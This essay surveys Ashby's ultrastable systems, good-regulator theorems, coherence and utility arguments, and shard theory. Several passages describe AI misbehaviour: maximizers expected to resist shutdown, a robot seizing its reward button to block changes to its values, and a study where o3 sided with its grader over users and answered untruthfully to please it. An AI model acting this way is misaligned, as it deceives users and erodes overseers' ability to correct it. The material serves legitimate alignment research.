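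The anemone also shows a drawback of separation, since what one side learned did not help the other. In many tasks the parts cannot succeed separately, because the right movement of one depends on the others, as with the engine driver's elbow. For example, a tongue and a jaw that adapted without any connection could not learn to chew.

Ashby therefore proposes an intermediate arrangement, in which many of the main variables are "part-functions", quantities that change during some periods and stay constant during others. While a variable is constant it passes on no disturbance, so the parts on either side of it are temporarily independent. The system can then divide into smaller pieces and rejoin as its state changes. A learner-driver who tries to change gear finds the car heading for the pavement. On Ashby's view, a skilled driver has learned to keep the two actions independent as well as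 to coordinate them, and so can change gear without affecting the steering.

*Explorability and the origin of network sparsity in living systems* (2017) gives the general idea some support. It defines "explorability" as a measure of how well a network of interacting parts can adapt to changes. In networks of 20 parts, a sparse, tree-like network had higher explorability than denser ones with extra random links, and average explorability fell as the number of connections increased.

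Loose joining makes the search fast only if the system's divisions match those of its task, so that it can solve one piece at a time. If they don't match, each part keeps disrupting the solutions of the others. Ashby's fix therefore replaces some of the difficulty of finding the settings with the difficulty of getting the right structure. Later experiments with simulated robots and gene networks suggest that getting the right structure is considerably difficult.

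### Robots with inverted vision

Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots that steer towards lights. Each artificial neuron in the robot's controller has a permitted range of activity, and its connections begin to change when its activity leaves that range. These activities stand in for essential variables. Simulated evolution selected robots that approached one light after another over a long period and also kept their neurons within range.

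Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right vision, although evolution had selected them only for performance under normal vision. At first they could no longer find the lights. In most cases this drove neurons out of range and set off changes in the connections, and after a long period of failure the robots approached lights again. They also eventually adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their motors and sensors.

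The robot has no measure of its success at reaching lights, so only the activity of its neurons can trigger a change in its connections. It recovers because evolution favoured controllers in which approaching a light and keeping the neurons in range went together. Other connections could bring the neurons back into range while the robot sat in the dark. The qualification "in most cases" also matters, because if inverted vision ruins a robot's steering but leaves its neurons within range, nothing prompts the connections to change. This is another form of the problem with badly placed critical states.

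Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, repeated the experiment with alternating vision, much as Ashby had alternated the homeostat's environment. Their robot had a three-neuron controller, and they swapped its light sensors every 250 seconds over a lifetime of 15,000 seconds. After the first swap, it went round in circles and made little progress towards the light. Its performance with inverted vision then rose steadily over about the first 10,000 seconds, while its performance with normal vision stayed near the maximum. By the end it could handle both conditions and no longer had to leave the permitted range to switch between them. It still reached the light under normal vision, but its internal activity had changed, so a different mechanism was producing the same behaviour.

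This robot kept an old ability while it gained a new one, which the homeostat usually cannot do. But Santos and colleagues had evolved it to do this, using a score that rewarded robots for doing badly with inverted vision early in life and well later on. Evolution had also given each connection a rule for how it changed. Most of these rules made the direction of change depend on the activity of the neurons at the connection's two ends, so the changes were not random. A long search over many generations had therefore found a good way to search before the robot's life began. The experiment shows that internal limits can guide a return to useful behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how long a blind search would take to find the same connections.

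### Random search in large networks

A purely random search is the subject of Schreier, Soen and Brenner (2017), in *Exploratory adaptation in large random networks*. They wanted to know how a single cell could survive a challenge for which evolution had given it no ready response. In their model, a large number of quantities **x** stand for the activities of genes and other molecules, and change according to

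d**x**/d*t* = *W*φ(**x**) − **x**

where *W* contains the strengths of the connections, and φ levels off, which limits the influence of any one component. A weighted sum of the **x**'s, called *y*, represents some trait of the cell. The cell has to keep *y* within a permitted range. While *y* is outside the range, the connection strengths wander at random, and when *y* settles inside it, the wandering stops.

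This is very close to Ashby's scheme, except that the settings drift instead of jumping. As in the homeostat, the search has no information about which connections to change or in which direction. Schreier and colleagues note that one might expect such a search to fail in a system with so many parts. They ran it on sets of 500 networks and counted how many reached a stable state in the permitted range within 2,000 time steps.

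In networks of 1,500 components, success depended heavily on the pattern of connections. About half the networks succeeded when a few components, called hubs, each acted on a very large number of others. When Schreier and colleagues reversed the connections, so that a few components each received a very large number of them, only 3% succeeded. Adding eight outgoing hubs to another type of network raised its success rate from zero to about 40%. Removing the main hubs from a type that often succeeded lowered its rate, but removing the same number of components at random did not. The pattern mattered much less in networks of up to about 200 components.

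Half of these networks succeeded despite Ashby's arithmetic, partly because the demand on them was mild. A single number had to come within a fairly wide range, and a great many combinations of the 1,500 components would satisfy it. Schreier and colleagues call the task "modest". When they narrowed the range, the success rate fell sharply, but the search still did much better than chance. In one case where *y* spent only 2% of its time in the required range without any search, about 20% of the networks settled there with it.

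The other reason is that Ashby's calculation assumes the components settle independently, and these did not. Schreier and colleagues suggest that a hub coordinates the many components it acts on, so that random changes can add up to a coherent movement of *y* instead of cancelling out. They also found that networks with outgoing hubs more often came to rest even with no demand on them and no search, so a blind search in such a network has many more resting places to find.

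Ashby's solution was to limit how much the parts influence one another, whereas here it helped to give a few parts very wide influence. The two results are compatible because both changes replace the need for a thousand separate chance events with a requirement that is easier to meet. In both cases, blind search succeeds in a large system only if the system already has a favourable structure, which the search doesn't provide.

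### Whether a good regulator needs a model

A system that knew something about its environment could avoid most of this searching. Ashby came to think that successful regulators must have such knowledge in some form. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concludes that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, has to learn by forming models of its surroundings, but the paper's theorem proves much less than that.

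It concerns a system whose state *S* varies at random and a regulator that responds with an action *R*. The state and action together determine an outcome *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*). The regulator's policy is the probability *p*(*R*|*S*) of each action in each state. A regulator counts as optimal if it makes the entropy of *Z* as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

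Suppose the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state *s*, and the two lead to different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. Always taking the action that leads to it would make that outcome more common and the other rarer, which always lowers the entropy, so the original policy was not optimal. In an optimal policy, all the actions the regulator might take in state *s* therefore lead to the same outcome. The regulator may still choose among them at random, but it gains nothing by doing so. If it always picks the same one, *R* becomes a function of *S*, written *R* = *h*(*S*), which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

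Conant and Ashby concede that not all optimal regulators are models in this sense, and say that the others are "unnecessarily complex". The "every" in their title is therefore too strong even on their own terms. "Model" is also a generous word for *h*. A heating controller that turns the heat on in cold weather and off in warm weather satisfies the theorem with a two-line table. As *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out, *h* may even give the same action in every state, in which case the action carries no information. A low-entropy outcome also doesn't have to be desirable. A thermostat that holds a room at 350°F (177°C) with near certainty does very well by this measure.

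The theorem also assumes that the regulator's action can depend on the exact state of the system, whereas the homeostat's search responds only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby consider regulation that waits for an error inferior, because some error always has to get through. In their example of regulation that doesn't wait, ice-cold air blows past a cow, the nerves in its skin register the cold, and its brain warms up without cooling first.

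Ashby's own machine illustrates how little "model" can mean. In the ring of three magnets, the search made up for one reversed link by reversing another, so someone who knew the wiring could have worked out the position of Ashby's hand control from the position of the switch. In the alternating run, the successful setting was the same for both positions of the control, so it gave no clue to the current one. The settings found in both cases kept the magnets within their limits. A successful regulator may therefore contain information about its environment, though not necessarily about every feature that varies.

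In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem that suits Ashby's animals better. They replace minimal entropy with a "good set", the combined states of agent and environment that count as acceptable. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of states that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. This is close to Ashby's idea of a stable field within the limits of the essential variables. Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can consistently interpret the internal states of any such agent as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates in response to what it senses.

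However, the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who chooses the good set and may have several interpretations to choose from. The beliefs may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why artificial life researchers keep building agents that do their tasks with apparently no model. So neither theorem lets anyone infer from an agent's success that it has a rich internal model of the world or plans with one.

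### Search with a direction

Gradient descent avoids the long wait in another way. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each weight, whereas a failed trial in the homeostat shows only that the current settings failed.

Suppose a system has *N* settings between 0 and 1, and each has to come within 0.05 of a target value. A random draw succeeds for one setting about one time in ten, so a blind search for all of them together takes about 10<sup>*N*</sup> draws. Now let the loss be the sum of the squared distances from the targets, and use gradient descent to reduce it. The slope for each setting is twice its distance from the target, so with a step size of 0.1 each step removes a fifth of every distance. After 14 steps all the distances are below 0.05, whether *N* is twenty or a billion, because 0.8<sup>14</sup> is about 0.044.

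Real networks are harder to train than this, because their weights interact and the slope at one point may not reliably predict the loss farther away. But the slope still gives a direction for changing all the weights at once, without anyone first dividing the network into separate parts. Reinforcement learning provides less information, because a reward comes without a slope, but the training program can still estimate a useful direction by comparing the rewards of many sampled actions.

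Gradient descent, however, needs a graded measure of failure and a way to calculate how each weight affects that measure, whereas Ashby's search needs only a signal that something has crossed a limit. Gradient descent also shares some of the homeostat's problems. The local slope doesn't show whether there is a sudden drop ahead, and a network trained on one task and then on another often loses much of its skill at the first, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

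Training a network with billions of weights requires information about which way to change them, so Ashby's blind search cannot explain how such networks came to behave as they do. His idea of limits does not depend on the search being blind, and it gives the search a stopping point. The homeostat stops changing its settings once its magnets stay within 45 degrees, however clumsily they move. Gradient descent on an ordinary loss has no such threshold, so it keeps changing a network that already performs well enough as long as some change would lower the loss.

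## Goals as utility functions

Like gradient descent on an ordinary loss, an agent that maximizes the expected score from a utility function has no threshold at which to stop improving. The main support for this picture of a goal, which may look crude, is a theorem that derives the scores from a few conditions on preferences that don't involve scores.

### The utility theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one entry. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

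- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

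An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility,

*EU* = Σ *p*(*o*) *u*(*o*)

where *p*(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o*. Suppose an agent likes coffee best, then tea, then water. Coffee can have utility 1 and water 0, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. If the agent is indifferent between a certain cup of tea and a 70% chance of coffee with a 30% chance of water, tea has utility 0.7. An observer can then predict choices that the agent has never faced. For example, it will prefer a 40% chance of coffee (0.4) to a 50% chance of tea (0.35), if it gets water otherwise.

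The theorem shows only that the agent's preferences are the same as if it contained the utility function and did the sum, not that it actually does so.

### Money pumps

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that preferences should satisfy the axioms because people who violate them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. He imagines a new professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (A), with an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) as alternatives. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious post pays only a little less, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The dean charges $20 for each of three exchanges: A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The professor now has the original offer again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

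A professor who knew the dean's plan could avoid this. In the basic version that Gustafsson analyses, the professor pays only in the last exchange. A professor who looks ahead sees that accepting B will lead to paying for A. Having C is better than having A and paying for it, so the professor accepts C and turns down B.

Gustafsson therefore puts the payment first. The dean offers to let the professor pay a little now and keep A for certain. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if the professor refuses again, to swap A for C. The professor reasons backwards. At the last offer, the professor would choose C over A, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C. The professor would choose B there, so the opening offer is a choice between B and paying to keep A. The professor pays, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for nothing. With more rounds,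 the total payment can exceed $1,000,000.

Gustafsson finds similar arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he finds only something close to one.

### From rational people to capable machines

Many writers on AI alignment turn this argument about rationality into a prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) examines this claim. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) explains the reasoning before criticizing it. If people could spot an exploitable inconsistency in an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could spot it too and remove it, so people should expect such an agent to look to them like an expected utility maximizer.

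Training gives this prediction some independent support. If training rewards results, a policy that repeats a cycle of choices, losing resources at each step, will get less reward than one that doesn't, so training should tend to remove such cycles. This argument doesn't require the system to reflect on its own preferences.

The prediction matters for safety because many of the same writers expect utility maximizers to seek power and resist shutdown. If every capable agent becomes a maximizer, Ashby's kind of goal would at best describe agents at an early stage, or it would be a utility function stated in different terms.

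### An ultrastable system in utility terms

The obvious candidate for the disguised function is

*U* = 1 if every essential variable stays within its limits, and *U* = 0 otherwise.

The expected value of *U* is then the probability that all the essential variables stay within their limits. *U* fits Conant and Ashby's description of good regulation as keeping events within an acceptable set, without ranking the events in that set.

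The candidate utility function captures much of the model. Good values of one essential variable cannot offset a failure in another, so a perfect body temperature does not make up for a fatal fall in a cat's blood pressure. The function also gives the same score to very different behaviours, such as the two stable arrangements of Ashby's ring of three magnets.

Unlike a utility maximizer, an ultrastable system never compares its options. Suppose two of its settings, A and B, are currently stable, but a typical disturbance has a 1% chance of dislodging the system from A and a 10% chance of dislodging it from B. A maximizer that knew this would always choose A. An ultrastable system keeps whichever setting it happens to reach until a disturbance dislodges it, then searches again, so its current setting depends on its history. If each search is equally likely to end at A or B, the system will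 still spend about 91% of its time in A, excluding time spent searching, because A lasts ten times as long on average.

The two also differ after a failure. Once an essential variable has gone outside its limits, *U* is 0 whatever happens next, so a maximizer of *U* has no reason to recover. An ultrastable system keeps searching for as long as it still works. One can repair the function by counting the seconds that the variables spend within their limits. But a maximizer of that total would look for the quickest way back, whereas Ashby's system tries settings in an order that has nothing to do with speed. (Homeostatic reinforcement learning does have an equivalence result that connects reward with regulation, but it relies on a graded measure of distance from the set points.)

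An ultrastable system is closer to a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that meets a fixed threshold, than to a utility maximizer. The comparison is loose, because a satisficer can evaluate an option before choosing it, while the homeostat can test a setting only by running with it.

### Whether anyone could exploit it

The professor loses money by exchanging one acceptable position for another. An ultrastable system keeps a setting until it reaches a critical state, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of such exchanges just by making offers.

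Someone could still take things from an ultrastable system. Suppose a robot's one essential variable is its battery charge, its settings start to jump at 30%, and it fails permanently at 10%. A thief drains one percentage point of charge each day. The robot's charge falls from 100% to 30% before its behaviour changes. Its settings then jump until it happens on behaviour that keeps the thief away or restores the charge, which it must do within about 20 days. If it succeeds in time, its loss is limited, whereas the professor keeps losing money until none is left.

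Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the robot cares about. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, defines a strategy as dominated if some other strategy is better in a respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Losing the first 69 points doesn't matter to a robot that cares only about staying out of critical states, but it does matter to one that cares about *U*, since a smaller reserve makes failure more likely when something else goes wrong. A maximizer of *U* would defend its reserve from the first day if doing so had no downside. The ultrastable robot is therefore exploitable when judged by *U*, the utility function that seemed to describe it, but not when judged by the standard built into its mechanism. This is a reason to doubt that *U* is its implicit goal.

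A person can also keep such a system searching by interfering with it. If no setting of the homeostat had been stable with Ashby's connection in both directions, he could have kept it searching indefinitely by repeatedly reversing the connection. But someone can also keep a utility maximizer from its goal by repeatedly rearranging its surroundings, so this weakness isn't specific to ultrastable systems.

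### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's objection is that describing something as a utility maximizer may say nothing about it. Take any policy at all. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, and any departure from it scores less, so the policy maximizes this function. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches, and for the homeostat if the function assigns 1 to each jump its switches make. In this sense every system is a utility maximizer, including an ultrastable one.

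Gustafsson faces the same difficulty. The professor could claim to dislike paying a given price for A more when A could have been kept for free. With enough such distinctions, any series of choices becomes consistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. This may be a good rule for judging people, but it's less useful for predicting machines, because training might produce a system that responds to a difference no sensible person would care about.

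Ngo broadly agrees with Shah, though he thinks the issue is more complex than Shah allows. The best reply is in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), where Katja Grace grants that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can make some behaviour more probable. Suppose an agent wants several things in the world, but wastes effort because its preferences conflict. If it removes the conflicts, it will probably get more of what it wants and look more goal-directed. The twitching robot remains possible, but few agents will end up twitching because they removed such conflicts.

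This reply seems right for agents that already care about outcomes, but it gives no reason to expect other agents to start caring about them. Shah allows for this by distinguishing the claim that intelligence alone makes an agent goal-directed, which he rejects, from the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed agents. The pressure Grace describes would also have little effect on an ultrastable system, which has no conflicting preferences to resolve. If such a system became a maximizer, the cause would more likely be an engineer or a training program that rewarded better results.

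Despite the objection, some utility functions are more informative than others. To write down Shah's function for the twitching robot, one must already know every twitch, so the function predicts nothing new. The function based on essential variables takes one line to write, and it predicts that the homeostat's magnets will usually end up within 45 degrees of the centre, whichever connection Ashby reverses. It is a poor account of how they get there, since it doesn't predict which switch will move.

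### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. Alignment writers often cite "coherence theorems", meaning proofs that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cite proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a utility function but does not concern losses. The Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

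Thornley thinks a capable agent could do without the completeness axiom. An agent may have no preference between two options because it is indifferent between them, or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg.

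A money pump can exploit agents with such gaps. The owner of the egg exchanges it for the album, and later exchanges the album for the egg, which now has a dollar's worth of damage. The owner has no preference between the items in either exchange, but ends up with something worse than the original egg. Thornley proposes that agents never take an option they like less than one they have already turned down, which forbids the second exchange. Thornley proves that this rule never forces agents to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, that they know in advance what offers are coming, and that they can reason backwards from later choices.

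One critic compared Thornley's complaint to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting just because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from earlier writers, and that no theorem meets it. His reply settles the wording more than the substance. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up essay, states the claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

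An undominated choice can fail to maximize. Suppose one coat gives 3 points of comfort in rain and none in sun, another gives none in rain and 3 in sun, and a third gives 1 in either. Neither of the first two dominates the third, because each does worse in one kind of weather. But whatever the chance of rain, one of the first two has an expected comfort of at least 1.5, so the third never has the highest. Someone who needs at least 1 point in any weather would still choose the third. That choice does maximize if one counts only whether comfort reaches 1, so whether the person is a maximizer depends on what is measured.

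A stronger reply to Thornley is that his proof assumes agents know what offers are coming, and few real agents do. The assumption is fair in an argument about rationality, since nobody is irrational for losing to a trader with better information. But alignment writers are making a prediction about trained systems, and training that rewards results will penalize a loss whether or not the system could have foreseen it. This pressure might gradually close the gaps in the system's preferences, but its strength is an empirical question that can't be settled by any of the theorems.

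Thornley's distinction also corrects the translation of ultrastability into utilities, which makes the homeostat look indifferent among all the settings that keep it stable. Its attitude is nearer to a preferential gap, if it makes sense to speak of its attitude at all. If one of its unused settings were made much more robust, an agent that cared about *U* and had been indifferent would switch to that setting, but the homeostat would stay where it was. The homeostat doesn't follow Thornley's rule, since it keeps no record of the settings it has left and may go back to one that failed. It avoids the money pump because it never gives up a working setting in exchange for another.

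### Goals too complex to compute

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that utility functions are the wrong way to describe goals. He draws on Ashby's late essay "Setting Goals in Cybernetic Systems" (1972, reprinted in Conant 1981, *Mechanisms of Intelligence*). On his reading, Ashby showed that achieving a goal means keeping many interconnected variables within desirable limits rather than reaching a single target state or maximizing a single quantity. Because the variables interact, nobody can judge them one at a time, and there are too many combinations for any physical computer to evaluate them all. Heylighen concludes that no one can specify a complete utility function.

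Hans Bremermann calculated the physical limit on how much information a given quantity of matter can process. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the Earth's entire history, could process about 10<sup>93</sup> bits. A row of 310 lamps, each on or off, has about twice that many possible patterns. Cyberneticists call problems beyond this limit transcomputable, and according to *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, Ashby first connected them with the control of systems in 1964. Heylighen remarks that even an optimal 500-word answer to a question is infeasible to compute.

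The numbers are right, but they are an argument against exhaustive search, not against utility functions. A utility function can have a short definition even when the set of outcomes is enormous. A computer can evaluate *U* for a thousand essential variables at one moment with at most two thousand comparisons, one for each upper and lower limit. The hard part is predicting what each action will lead to and going through all the actions.

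A maximizer can do that part approximately. A chess program cannot follow every possible game to its end, so it looks some moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and plays the best move it has found. Even so, it beats every human player. Ashby (1956) himself treated intelligence as a matter of appropriate selection, and a selection can be appropriate without being the best. Heylighen accepts that computing power helps a great deal in chess, but argues that it helps much less with societies, markets or the weather, where reliable information runs out. This may well be true, but a maximizer could still act on its estimates, even though they would be worse.

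Heylighen's account of how animals cope supports the same conclusion. Animals have internal tests, such as a bitter taste, that rule out bad options before those options can do harm. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these tests vicarious selectors. Heylighen argues that language models acquire something similar from human writing, which makes most senseless continuations improbable, and that forcing a model to serve one utility function would discard these filters. But expected utility theory doesn't require discarding them. A learned filter could propose ten sensible plans, and a utility function could then choose among them.

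An agent that must keep its essential variables within limits faces just as many combinations as a maximizer. Ashby shortened the search by dividing the problem into parts, but a maximizer can do the same.

Heylighen is more convincing about the difficulty of writing a utility function. A shopper might care about price, safety, beauty, sustainability and twenty other things. To combine them into one function, somebody has to decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, and whether the scores simply add up. Limits avoid some of this work, because a shopper who wants a chair that is safe enough and cheap enough can set each limit separately. But somebody still has to think of every limit that matters. If no chair meets them all, the shopper has to decide which limit to relax, and so has to weigh the criteria against each other after all.

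## Goals as learned influences triggered by context: shard theory

Shard theory is a hypothesis about the goals that training produces without anyone specifying them as utilities or limits. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published it in 2022 as a theory of human values, and alignment researchers soon applied it to AI. A shard is an influence on decisions, strengthened by past reward and active only in certain contexts. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, gives an example in its summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A friend's smile triggers reward in a person's brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke.

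### How a shard forms and competes

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who comes to like juice. They assume that genes can't specify a liking for juice pouches but can make the taste of sugar rewarding. One day the baby gets a pouch into its mouth by chance. The reward strengthens the computations that had just led it to do so, perhaps no more than "if a pouch is in front of my face, grab it". Later rewards strengthen earlier steps, such as reaching for a pouch or crawling towards one. The baby is also learning to predict its surroundings, and this learned influence on its behavior gradually attaches to its idea of juice, so it may look for a pouch it can't see.

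Suppose the baby has also learned to approach adults, because their attention was rewarding. When it sits between a juice pouch and its grandmother, both influences are active, and each makes certain plans more likely, which Turner and Pope describe as bidding. If the pouch is close, the baby probably goes for the juice. If someone hides the pouch behind a cushion, the juice influence may weaken, and the baby turns to its grandmother instead. Anyone fitting a single utility function to this baby would find that its preferences seem to keep changing. In shard theory, the baby's values are the whole set of influences, and the balance between them shifts with the situation.

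### Why reward need not be the goal

Turner argued in a related essay that reward is not the "optimization target" of a trained agent. The argument starts from what reward does in the training program. In a simple kind of reinforcement learning, an agent takes action *a* in state *s* and receives reward *R*, and the program then changes the weights by

Δθ = η*R* ∇log π(*a*|*s*)

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more probable in that state, and *R* affects only how far the weights move. The network doesn't receive *R* as an input, so it can earn a great deal of reward without containing anything that represents reward.

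Turner imagines a person who trains a robot to clear up litter by pressing a reward button each time it puts some in the bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to that action, which concerned litter, bins and arm movements. Later the robot learns that the button produces reward, and it could press the button itself. But it chooses using the influences it already has, which favour plans that put litter in the bin. Pressing the button would also train the robot to press buttons, so it would clear up less litter. A robot that foresaw this would have a reason to leave the button alone, although Pope remarks that it might still seek control of the button to stop other people from changing its values.

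Turner argues that training selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward. This is his reply to the objection that selecting agents for high reward should produce agents that pursue it. If the goal in every training run is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people don't aim to do that. Some theorems guarantee that certain learners will end up maximizing reward, but they assume that the learner tries everything. Most people, for example, avoid becoming addicted to cocaine, which is very rewarding, by never trying it.

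Turner originally confined the argument to training methods like the one above, and *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. One reason is that even a simple training method could produce a network that has learned to plan for reward. This becomes more likely as the training tasks get more varied, because fewer substitutes accompany reward in all of them. Language models are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen computations about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

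Some recent evidence goes against Turner's original expectation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. They trained two copies of the model from each stage on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewarded one style of code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in style between the copies shows how far the model sides with the grader. This difference tended to grow during training, while the differences between authorities other than the grader stayed small. The late model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader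 rewarded. In a separate example, when asked for a random odd number, a late version returned 4 because a stray block of data indicated a grader that rewarded even numbers.

These results fit Turner's account of the mechanism, since reward should strengthen computations about the grader if they helped earn that reward. They fit less well with the expectation that such computations would remain a minor influence. But Højmark and colleagues didn't try to distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. Writing code in the style a grader likes is also less extreme than seizing control of the reward.

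### The mouse and the cheese

The best-known experimental support for shard theory comes from a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 computer-generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Under Turner's supervision, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then studied the network's behaviour when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). If shard theory is right, the network should have acquired influences towards both the cheese and the top-right corner, because both were associated with reward during training.

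Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse has to choose between a route to the cheese and a route to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many others it went to the corner, and in a few it reached neither. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore predict the outcome as often as the mouse reached it, while a simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time. The model used three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the choice point to the cheese, and the path from the choice point to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even when the path was equally long. A planner that cared only about the number of steps would ignore that distance, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to trigger the pursuit. Using the three distances removes a little over a third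 of the wrong guesses and leaves the rest unexplained.

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like a coarse map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the mouse's most probable move at the choice point changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. Setting one point in one channel to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, and it ignored the real cheese on the way.

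This control was only partial, and it was weaker for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must contain cheese-tracking circuits that the study didn't find.

Mini and colleagues also recorded how the network's activity changed when they removed the cheese from a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. They found a similar pattern for the corner, and adding it made the mouse more likely to go there. The two edits worked together without interfering, as one would expect if the influences are fairly separate. Oddly, adding the cheese pattern didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't make it seek the corner less.

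It's less clear that these edits changed the network's goals. A plastic piece of cheese could redirect a real mouse by changing its beliefs without changing its tastes. The edited channels track where the cheese is, and Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese pattern often has the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. The evidence for goals that depend on context therefore comes mainly from the unedited network's choices in mazes.

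### Later evidence

Later studies of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, found something closer to planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) identified internal activity that encoded where the boxes would go, and changing that activity changed how the boxes later moved. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs of planning even in a single-layer version of the network. The networks had no built-in planner and learned from reward alone.

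*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network plans. The network stores its plan in channels, each for one direction. High activity at a square in the "right" channel means a box there will go right. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so another path can take over. When the researchers repeatedly wiped the memory of the 59 channels that store paths, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

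A bundle of reflexes would not work like this, so the Sokoban studies count against the crudest reading of shard theory, but not against Turner and Pope's version, which allows shards to influence a planner. The 2024 study also found no mechanism for comparing plans by value. Stronger paths suppress weaker ones, which is similar to shards bidding against each other. But Sokoban rewards only one kind of success, so it is a poor test for competing goals.

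In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied competing goals in 108 maze agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents on a second object. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and counted which one each agent reached first. The agents retained preferences for features of their first goal after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent formed a weaker preference for the new one.

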